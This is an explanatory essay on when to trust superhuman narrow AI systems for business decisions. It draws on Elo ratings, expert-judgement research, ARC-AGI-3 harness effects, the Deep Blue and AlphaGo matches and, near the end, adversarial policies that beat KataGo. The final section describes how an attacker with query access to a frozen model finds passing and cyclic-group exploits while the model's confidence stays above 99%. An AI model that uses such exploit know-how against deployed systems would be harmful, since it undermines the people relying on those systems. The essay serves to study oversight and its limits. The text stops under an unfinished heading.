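# Delegating decisions to systems that beat humans at narrow games: verifying outputs and calibrating trust

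## What a win at a game measures, and what a business decision requires

Delegating a decision to a machine means acting on its output without first working out the answer another way. Lenders already do this with small loans, and the case for doing it more widely often starts with board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading Go players of his generation, in 2016. The argument is that a program that can outplay the best humans at games this hard should also be able to set prices or choose investments better than managers do. Whether that follows depends on what a win measures and what the person delegating needs to know.

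Deep Blue and AlphaGo were narrow systems, each built or trained for one kind of task. A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best humans on average under stated test conditions. A superhuman system can still make gross errors on individual outputs, so it helps to distinguish average-case performance (how well a system does over ordinary inputs) from worst-case performance (how badly it can do on the inputs that suit it least). The overseer is the person or organisation that must decide whether to accept a system's output. Verification is any check of whether a particular output is correct or good enough. When overseers cannot verify an output, they rely on trust.

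In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the output. An operator can trust an automatic controller without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on. Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's capability, and it leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when their navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, where trust falls short of capability, leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

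Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the kind of case at hand. Suppose a system is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and nine cases in ten are routine. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 95%. An overseer who trusts it at 95% in every case is slightly too wary of the routine cases and far too confident about the unusual ones. Lee and See call the remedy specificity, meaning trust that varies with the function, the situation and the moment.

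### What a rating measures

Chess has something that most occupations lack, a standard measure of skill. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, mention chess ratings as one of the rare cases in which a number, and not the opinion of colleagues, fixes how good an expert is. The usual scale is named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

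E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. After each game the rating moves by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets the size of the step. With K = 20, a favourite who leads by 400 points gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

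A rating is therefore a summary of results, and anyone can compute it without understanding the moves. The formula describes each player by one number, so it cannot represent a player who beats every strong opponent but loses to one odd style of weak play. A rating also takes many games to estimate accurately. In a five-game match without draws, a player exactly as strong as the opponent will win four or more games about 19% of the time. Finally, a rating counts all losses the same. In business, an adviser who is right 91% of the time, a success rate that would mark a dominant chess player, loses money on average if each good decision earns $1 million and each bad one costs $20 million. The expected result per decision is 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 20, a loss of about $0.9 million.

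### What games supply and business often lacks

Ratings work as well as they do because of how board games are built.

| | Chess and Go | Many business decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The same moves are legal in every game | Competitors, customers and regulators change what is possible, sometimes in response to the decision |
| Known state | Both players see the whole board | Costs, demand and rivals' plans are partly hidden |
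| Undisputed score | Both sides agree who won | Profit, growth and risk point different ways, and managers disagree about the weights |
| Fast feedback | The result comes at the end of the game | The result comes after months or years, mixed with the effects of other causes |
| Unlimited practice | A program can play itself as often as its computers allow | Each trial costs real money, and few cases closely resemble each other |

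AlphaGo made heavy use of the last row. It learned first from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, as Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis recalls in his tenth-anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called the two kinds of learning environment "kind" and "wicked". Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises kind environments as those with accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones as those where feedback is absent or biased. Weather forecasting is kind, since the forecaster soon learns whether it rained. Hogarth's best-known wicked case, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands in between,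 so he infected the patients and his predictions came true. A retailer can fool itself in the same way if it gives the best shelf space to the products its forecast favours, because the placement raises their sales and makes the forecast look accurate.

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fireground commanders whose quick decisions were often excellent. They agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and clear feedback. A burning building gives signs that it will collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Public information that predicted a share price would already be in the price, so a trader learns much less from years of experience. In both fields,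 an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

These conditions concern human intuition and do not apply unchanged to machines. Statistical methods often beat people in noisy environments because an algorithm applies a weak cue the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which algorithms did better in about half, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Even so, the algorithms were often wrong. An irregular environment therefore does not justify keeping the decision with a human, but whoever makes it should be expected to have only modest accuracy. Kahneman and Klein consider an algorithm worth building only if there is confidence in the list of variables, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies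 the cost, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete. They also want people to keep supervising it.

### Routing, pricing and an acquisition

Planning a delivery round is close to the kind end. The addresses are known, the map changes slowly, and the company gets the drivers' actual times the same evening. Ten stops allow 3,628,800 different orders, too many for a dispatcher to compare by hand, but the dispatcher can check that a proposed round is shorter than yesterday's by adding up eleven distances for each. A bad plan wastes an hour or two, so the company can collect hundreds of results before it relies on the system. The weak point is the score, because a program that minimises distance will ignore promised delivery times and drivers' breaks unless someone has included them.

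Pricing is harder, although it produces plenty of data. The Stanford economist Susan Athey used the example of a hotel to explain why, in a talk reported by Chipman (2018) in *Susan Athey*. A program that learns from past prices and occupancy will correctly conclude that the hotel is full when prices are high. If managers use that program to set prices, it will imply that raising the price fills rooms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hotel charges $100 in quiet weeks and sells 50 rooms a night, and charges $200 in busy weeks and sells 95. The program would predict revenue of $19,000 a night at $200. But in a quiet week perhaps 20 guests would pay that much, and revenue would fall from $5,000 to $4,000. The program may have forecast every past night very accurately, but the records don't show how many rooms the hotel would have sold at a different price on the same night, and predicting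 those records better doesn't fill the gap. The hotel can estimate this by varying prices at random across comparable nights, though it would lose some revenue during the trial.

Acquisitions fall near the wicked end. A company that buys two firms a year and needs five years to judge each purchase has about ten scored cases after a decade. Someone tossing a coin would get seven or more of ten such calls right 17% of the time, so a record of seven out of ten is weak evidence of skill. The company also never observes what would have happened had it declined. Athey notes that success in ten-year loans and long-term investments takes so long to measure that a model can become outdated well before anyone notices. Skill at a related task may not carry over, so it can't replace a track record. Kahneman and Klein note that financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well and still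 be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust may be the wrong tool here. They separate small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes can be listed, from large-world problems, in which goals and outcomes are only partly known or cannot be known. Calibrating trust requires a settled question and a correct answer to compare with the system's. A board that asks whether to buy a given firm may not have settled whether it should buy anything. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and they accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. For an acquisition, it suggests giving the system the parts with checkable answers, such as forecasting the target's sales for next quarter, and leaving the choice of question to the board.

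### How a novice can judge an expert

An overseer weaker than the system is in the position of a layperson before experts, a problem as old as Plato. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone can justifiably prefer one of two disagreeing experts while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, for their own view and against the other's;
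- agreement from additional experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people able to judge them, including degrees and other credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' past track records.

Arguments give a novice only limited help, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. This is some evidence that the first side knows more, though a polished debater can create the same impression.

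Agreement between experts is weaker evidence when they did not reach their views independently. Suppose a claim is as likely true as false, and an expert endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. One endorsement multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 80%. A second endorsement from an equally good expert who reached the view independently raises it to 94%. If the second expert copies the first, the probability stays at 80%, no matter how many others do the same. Two programs trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, so an overseer who consults both should give the second opinion less weight than an independent one.

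On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best source. A novice seems unable to score answers in a field they do not understand, but Goldman replies that a statement only experts can assess at one time can be open to everybody later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town on the day can see whether it happens. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if the onlookers never learn how it is done.

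Match victories persuade for the same reason, since a spectator who cannot follow the play can still see who won. But a victory is only one of the five kinds of evidence, a track record, and it covers a single domain. In Goldman's account, expertise is always about some set of questions, and Kahneman and Klein found that it is uneven even within professions. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable, for example, may do much worse at spotting fraud. A Go program's record supports a confident bet on its next game of Go, but it contains no scored pricing decisions.

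Goldman assesses the expert rather than the disputed question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, proposes abandoning the problem he posed but grants that he had good reason for this approach, because trained experts have too large an advantage for a novice to settle the question unaided. With machines, however, a novice can sometimes check the output directly. The dispatcher who adds up eleven distances, for example, does not need to be good at finding routes.

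### A score belongs to a set-up as well as to a model

Even within one domain, a track record comes with conditions attached. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so that a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI models on it through a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can keep from one step to the next. On one day in September 2026 the foundation published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The full results, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cover six levels of reasoning effort:

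| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The choice of harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the adapter runs also cost less. ARC Prize considers both figures valid for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with features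 its own developer built.

News reports left out this distinction when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, which had printed the same comparison itself, pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the set-up mattered for Sol.

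A company that connects such a model to its own databases and software has built another set-up, with its own memory and tools, so neither published score applies to it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, includes praise for the puzzle results near a promise that users can delegate tasks with greater confidence. OpenAI bases that promise on the model's grasp of what users want, which the puzzles were not designed to measure. OpenAI is also the seller, which on Goldman's list is a reason to look for a record on the buyer's own tasks.

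### What carried over from games

Still, research on games did lead to useful work elsewhere. Hassabis traces a line from AlphaGo through AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone, to scientific systems. AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional structures of proteins well enough that DeepMind released predictions for some 200 million of them, and the work earned Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's methods to formal mathematics. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms and found a new way to multiply matrices.

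This is DeepMind's account of its own success, and the links to AlphaGo vary in strength. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, whereas AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures and did not improve by playing against itself. In each case, DeepMind brought its methods and people to the new field but not the trained Go program. It had to build another system and test it on proteins or proofs, and Hassabis describes the scientific models as "highly specialized". The new fields also had ways to score results, as games do. Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, and a computer can run an algorithm and count its steps. This history gives a company good reason to try these methods on a business problem where it can score the results, but the company still has to test how well the new system performs on that problem.

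The argument from narrowness is harder to make against general models. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, in games whose rules it had to work out as it played. Nobody built it for one game, and its skill clearly extends beyond one. ARC Prize still declines to call the model generally intelligent, and notes that its puzzles have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. An acquisition lacks these features, although a delivery round comes very close to having them.

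## Deep Blue and AlphaGo: what observers could tell from single moves

An overseer with no other evidence may try to judge a system by examining its actions. The matches of 1997 and 2016 show how well this works in favourable conditions. Every move is on record, the players and commentators were experts, and the designers later explained several moves that had puzzled people.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

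Deep Blue generated the possible moves from the current position, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line in pawns, with a positive score if the computer had the advantage. The program then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its own best move, and played the move with the highest score against the best replies it had found.

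A shortcut called alpha-beta search lets a chess program skip many positions. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead after the opponent's best reply. If the first reply it examines to move B leaves it half a pawn behind, it can reject B without checking the other replies, because B is already worse than A. Collins (2017), in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's memoir, concludes that this method and faster computers would have beaten the champion within a few years anyway, with much less tuning than IBM's team did.

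Deep Blue used roughly 500 processors and examined some 200 million positions a second. People built its evaluation function by hand. Murray Campbell, who did much of that work, described it in *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006). The chips could recognise perhaps 8,000 patterns on the board, and the team had to decide how much each was worth and in what circumstances. They began with guesses based on an earlier machine, watched Deep Blue play, and adjusted the values. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin came in daily to play against it and reported moves that looked stupid, including some that the program had considered for an instant and dropped. For each one, Campbell had to find out whether the search or the evaluation was at fault, or whether the move was good and Benjamin was mistaken.

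Campbell often thought a move was a bug, investigated it at length, and found that every alternative lost or made the position much worse. Sensible play did not prove that the code was sound, either. He found that a program with horrendous errors could still play reasonable chess, because the search made up for much of what the evaluation got wrong.

### The 44th move of game 1

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch, held in New York in May 1997, he won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3.5–2.5 (Chessprogramming, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*).

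By the 44th move of game 1, Deep Blue was losing. Kasparov had two pawns, each two steps from becoming a queen. The program was about to give check with a rook, which would have prolonged the game. Instead it moved the rook to a square where it did nothing useful, and its team resigned after Kasparov's next move. Campbell told the radio reporter Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made the program switch moves at the last second, and that the move it played was random.

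Deep Blue's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, gives the same account in his memoir *Behind Deep Blue*. He adds that the bug was related to how the program managed its time, and that it had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. His colleague Joe Hoane fixed it the night after game 1. The bug probably didn't affect the result of that game. Campbell thought any expert could see that the position was lost, and in the line that ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* marks as best for White after the rook check, Kasparov still gets a new queen within ten moves.

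The passages from Hsu's book are quoted in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, during an online argument with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt. Hyatt had proofread Hsu's manuscript but forgotten the episode, and he first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. According to another participant, he had also suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have meant an incredibly deep search. He accepted that there had been a bug once someone quoted the book. By that account, a specialist with years of hindsight and no time pressure had taken a random move as a possible sign of deep search.

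The statistician Nate Silver argued in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Kasparov made the same mistake at the time. In a radio talk on the match, Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes Silver's claim that Kasparov took the counterintuitive play for "a sign of superior intelligence". According to Collins's summary of Silver's account, Kasparov supposed that the machine had found a checkmate twenty or more moves away and was trying to delay it, and this impression affected his play for the rest of the match and caused his defeat. Boyd thinks the effect on Kasparov's play will never be fully understood.

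### The resignation in game 2

Kasparov spent most of game 2 defending. At move 37 he expected Deep Blue to send its queen after his pawns, as he thought any computer would. It made a quiet bishop move that tightened its grip on the position, and Kasparov later accused IBM of letting a human intervene. Hyatt reproduces Deep Blue's own log for that move. The program searched repeatedly, going one step deeper each time, and recorded its preferred move and a score in hundredths of a pawn:

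| Depth in the log | Time elapsed | Preferred move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 seconds | Queen move | 53 |
| 10 | 33 seconds | Queen move | 55 |
| 11 | 182 seconds | Bishop move | 37 (queen move: 32) |

If Deep Blue had stopped after half a minute, it would have played the queen move Kasparov expected. An extra step of search cut that move's score from 55 to 32, and the bishop move finished ahead by a twentieth of a pawn. Hyatt gave the position to his own program, Crafty, which made the same switch within seconds. He concludes that the queen move never won a pawn and that Kasparov had miscalculated. He also agrees that the two moves are close and that the time limit largely determines which one a program plays. The log shows no sign of human intervention, but because IBM supplied it, it could not by itself settle an accusation against IBM.

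Seven moves later Kasparov gave a check, and Deep Blue moved its king toward the centre rather than the corner. On move 45 Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with a rook, and he resigned. The Independent reported during the match that he had probably resigned a drawn game for the first time in his life. Kasparov could have given up a bishop by moving his queen to e3, beside the exposed king. After Deep Blue took the bishop, a quiet rook move would have let the queen keep giving check. If the king cannot escape such checks, the same position eventually comes up three times and the game is a draw.

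Twenty years later, Kasparov explained his decision to resign in his memoir, *Deep Thinking*. Leto, a forum member, posted the passages in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. Kasparov had noticed that he could give up the bishop for some checks, but they looked hopeless to him. Computers are best at calculating long sequences of checks, and Deep Blue had passed up simple ways to make its king safe. He found it "inconceivable" that the machine would have allowed a draw in this way. He was also exhausted and demoralised, and wanted to leave the board. When he learned of the draw the next day, he was sure that he would never have resigned such a position against a human.

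Because Deep Blue had allowed the checks, Kasparov inferred that they did not lead to a draw, instead of calculating whether they did. This is overtrust in Lee and See's sense, except that the system was his opponent, not his adviser. In *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, the chess journalist Mig Greengard calls one of Deep Blue's last moves "a terrible error", because it put the king on the wrong one of two available squares.

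Checking the draw took much longer than resigning. A participant in *Deep Blue*, another online discussion of the game, recalls that several people spent all night using every computer they had to convince others that the position was drawn. One computer found an improvement for White, advancing a pawn on the edge of the board, and The Independent gave a pawn move for Black that answered it. In 2007 a chess enthusiast using the program Rybka claimed that White could keep up the attack in a different line. Ten years later MikeGL, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, published an improvement for Black that the newer program Stockfish 8 scored as exactly level. Another forum member still insisted that White was winning. The analysis is strong evidence for a draw, but it does not prove one.

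### Did the bug decide the match?

Nobody involved disputes that Deep Blue had the bug. But the bug beat Kasparov only if he mistook the rook move for a sign of deep calculation and played worse because of it.

Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up after game 1 trying to find the logic behind the rook move. He believes Kasparov missed the draw in game 2 because he overestimated the machine, but he told Foo that he did not know whether this was true and that only Kasparov could say. Greengard, Kasparov's aide, then asked Kasparov and reported that he called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his play. According to Collins, Kasparov says in *Deep Thinking* that he dismissed the move as the kind of inexplicable thing computers do in lost positions.

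Kasparov has a stake in the story and was writing long after the event, but his account is hardly flattering to him. In it, he collapses under pressure and throws away half a point. He also recalls in his memoir that, as he resigned game 2, he wondered how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could have played so well. This fits badly with Silver's theory, because someone who had been awed by the machine the day before would not describe it that way.

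Kasparov agrees with Campbell that he overestimated Deep Blue, but says the play in game 2 was the cause. His resignation in that game directly accounts for only half a point. If he had drawn it and every other result had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Any further effect depends on his state of mind, and he says that shame over the resignation made it nearly impossible for him to play.

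The score was level before game 6, which Kasparov lost in 19 moves after allowing Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a strong attack. According to Chessprogramming, he knew the sacrifice was dangerous but expected a computer not to play it, because computers did not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. He concluded from the speed of the reply that the team had stored the move in advance. Campbell calls the choice of opening a particularly poor decision, while Hyatt thinks Kasparov played his moves in the wrong order, and none of these explanations depends on a bug in game 1.

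Later programs have made the moves that did upset him somewhat less mysterious. Campbell said in 2005 that computers of the time could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue played. Kasparov now agrees, and his memoir includes an apology to the Deep Blue team. The engine on his laptop rates the famous bishop move only slightly above the queen move. Engine analysis cannot show what he believed on the night after game 1. The claim that the bug influenced him remains a conjecture, and Kasparov, the only person with direct knowledge, denies it.

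Popular accounts have made the story neater than the evidence supports. Kasparov's suspicions of cheating centred on game 2, and the log shows that the bishop move came from an ordinary search, yet TIME suggests that the glitch may have produced the move that made him suspicious. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* more carefully describes the link between the glitch and the result as speculation.

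### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go has a larger board than chess and far more legal moves at most turns. Nobody had written a good evaluation function for it by hand. DeepMind used neural networks, which are programs with millions of numerical settings that training adjusts to fit examples. The company published the design in *Nature* in January 2016, two months before a stronger version played Lee.

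AlphaGo's policy network gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict the move the human had chosen, which it did correctly 57% of the time. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games that AlphaGo had played against itself.

Tree search combined the two. AlphaGo simulated thousands of continuations from the current position, and at each step followed the move with the highest value of

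Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the probability the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When a simulation reached a new position, the program scored that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. When the search ended, the program played the move it had explored most often.

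The term u directs the search toward moves that a strong human would probably consider. If two moves have been tried equally often, one with P = 0.2 gets a bonus 2,000 times as large as one with P = 0.0001. As a move's number of trials N grows, its bonus shrinks and its simulated results count for more, so an unlikely move can still be chosen if it keeps doing well. However, the search may not try such a move often enough to show that it is good.

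### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo beat Lee 4 to 1 in Seoul in March 2016. At move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players often make this kind of move one line lower, but on the fifth line it normally concedes too much territory. The English-language commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, could not say whether the move was good or bad, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals who later studied the move came to regard it as strong.

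Lee's only win came in game 4. He was in trouble when he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre of the board at move 78. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, and its position collapsed.

Reports gave the figure "1 in 10,000" for both AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee's move 78. The figure is the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human would play that move in that position. It does not measure the quality of the move or the probability of winning. AlphaGo played move 37 despite the low estimate because its search had found good results there.

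Humans play such moves more often than a probability of 1 in 10,000 might lead one to expect. If 200 legal moves in a position each have that probability, a human has a 2% chance of playing one of them. Over a hundred turns in such positions, a human would play about two on average, and many moves this unlikely would be slips.

Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter on the day of the game that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when the value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87, so AlphaGo had made four moves, starting with the mistake, while the estimate suggested that it was ahead. It then played several moves that commentators thought were plainly bad, and resigned at move 180. Lee said in 2019 that he had won because of a bug in the program. If so, it was a different kind of bug from Deep Blue's, since nobody has pointed to a faulty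 line of code.

### How much a surprising move reveals

Deep Blue's rook move was random and AlphaGo's move 37 was strong, but both baffled experts, and looking harder at the moves did not reliably tell them apart. An observer also needs to know how often the system's strange moves are errors. Suppose a well-tested system produces ten strange moves in a thousand, of which nine are strong and one is an error. A strange move from it is then 90% likely to be strong. If a newer system produces the same nine strong moves but also 21 errors, a strange move from it is only 30% likely to be strong, even though it may look the same on the board.

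The observer therefore needs the system's record to know how often it breaks. Campbell had investigated so many strange moves by his programs that he could say such moves were almost always good, provided the team had debugged the program first. Hsu's team had known about the time-control bug for more than a month before game 1. Kasparov knew neither fact. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an article on the rematch, describes extensive secret preparation by IBM's team, and Kasparov says he had not seen any of the new machine's games. He calls keeping Deep Blue hidden "the strongest move of the match" and thinks that even one example of such a bishop move would have completely changed his reactions.

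Kasparov had based his trap in game 2 on how other chess computers usually played. That experience misled him about Deep Blue, which searched deeper. A company is in a similar position if it judges a new version of a forecasting program by its experience with the old one.

Mistakes can also look normal. Kasparov barely noticed Deep Blue's king move in game 2, though it was one of the moves that let him back into the game. An overseer who investigates every strange output will still miss errors like this. Greengard recalled the difficulty Kasparov faced when a machine that had just played like a god made an elementary mistake in the same game. A human who is playing well is less likely to make an elementary error a few moves later, but Deep Blue's strong play offered much less assurance of this than Kasparov supposed.

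### A system's confidence in its own move

AlphaGo kept a running estimate of its own chances of winning, which a puzzled observer would like to have. A single loss from a position rated at 70% does not show that the estimate was badly calibrated, since a correct 70% forecast fails three times in ten. But good calibration overall can hide weak cases, just as good overall accuracy can. Suppose, with invented figures, that the value network gives AlphaGo a 70% chance of winning in each of 100 positions. In 95 of them play is ordinary, and AlphaGo wins 73% of the time. In the other five the opponent has just played a move the program did not anticipate, and it wins 10% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 70%. The network therefore looks well calibrated to anyone who checks only the total, although its estimate is off by 60 points in the five positions where a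 warning would be most useful.

AlphaGo's confidence may fail in such positions because its search spends little time on moves that the policy network rates as improbable. When the opponent plays one, the program may have explored few of its consequences. The value network was trained on the program's games against itself, in which such moves would also have been rare. The same gap can therefore produce both a bad reply and a favourable estimate. This is an inference from the design, as DeepMind has not published a full diagnosis of game 4. People have since deliberately provoked failures in later Go programs, with much larger effects.

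Deep Blue's log contains a milder version of the problem. The queen move's score looked stable at 53 and then 55, but one more step of search lowered it to 32. The first two scores came from the same program searching nearly the same lines, so their agreement was weak support, much as a second expert who copies the first adds nothing in Goldman's problem.

Many companies plan to let a system act alone when its confidence is high and to send other decisions to a person. With a threshold of 60%, that rule would have allowed AlphaGo's error at move 79 and brought in a person only around move 87, too late to prevent the damage. A threshold of 80% would have caught the error, but it would also have sent people every position in which AlphaGo held only a moderate lead. The rule can still save work if the company has measured how often the system is right at each level of confidence, separately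 for routine and unusual cases. Cases unlike those the company has measured also need a check from outside the system.

### Grading the moves afterwards

Chess players can now check Deep Blue's moves by setting up any position from the 1997 match, letting a stronger program search it, and comparing the scores of the move Deep Blue played and the best alternative. When Hyatt did this with the bishop move in game 2, Crafty gave it 0.70 pawns and the queen move 0.51, a difference of 0.19. A gap that small means both moves were reasonable. An outright blunder may score several pawns worse than the best move, or turn a draw into a loss.

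Engines that could grade such moves became inexpensive, and Albert Silver wrote in *Komodo 8* (2014) that the best programs could outperform Deep Blue even on a smartphone. Continuing his re-analysis the following year, he compared the games with the computer's logs and reported a win that Kasparov had missed. According to The Conversation, the logs, which IBM released only after it had retired the machine, also show several big mistakes by Deep Blue. An engine's grade is still a judgement, as the long argument over the end of game 2 shows, but some chess positions have a known result. Deep Blue already carried tables giving the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and analysis that reaches one of these positions needs no further judgement.

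A firm can do something similar with its delivery rounds. It still has last March's addresses and driving times on file, so a better planner can work out how many miles the old one wasted. The hotel in the pricing example has a harder task, because it would need a model of how many guests would have come at another price, and the model may be wrong. An acquisition leaves almost nothing to replay, because the company never sees what would have happened had it declined. If a clearly stronger adviser had existed at the time, the company would have consulted it before buying. A better system ten years later might help to score the old decision and add to a track record, but the company will already have lived with the result.

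## KataGo: a superhuman player that amateurs can beat

Lee Sedol once found a weak spot in AlphaGo during a game. Researchers have since searched methodically for weak spots in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with tree search. It learned by playing against itself.

In ordinary play KataGo is far stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it in Seoul with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. As Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin lost the first game and won the other two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and Shin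 said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its strategy was an adversarial policy, one that wins by making a particular opponent play badly. The researchers used a frozen copy of KataGo that no longer learned from its games. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not see the network's internal settings.

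A program trained by self-play models its opponent as a copy of itself. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It also learned only from its own turns, so that it would not learn to imitate its opponent. Because it started from random play, it would have lost nearly every game against the full program. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo, and switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search whenever the attacker won often enough. They measured search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program evaluates before it moves.

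The attacker first discovered a trick with passing. A Go game ends when both players pass consecutively. With search switched off, KataGo passed when it seemed to have won, even though a few stray enemy stones still cancelled much of its territory under the rules for computer play. The attacker then passed too and won 99.9% of the games. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when this could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test. When they repeated the training against this patched version, they found a flaw that no such simple rule has fixed.

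### The ring

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it, which removes the whole group from the board.

The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, gradually filling the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which would free the points those stones occupy. It has many turns to do this but plays elsewhere, until the attacker fills the last empty point and removes the ring. Losing the ring is usually enough to decide the game. Researchers call the ring a cyclic group and the trick a cyclic attack.

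For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99%. It often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring. A company that had people review only low-confidence decisions would get no useful warning of a failure like this.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

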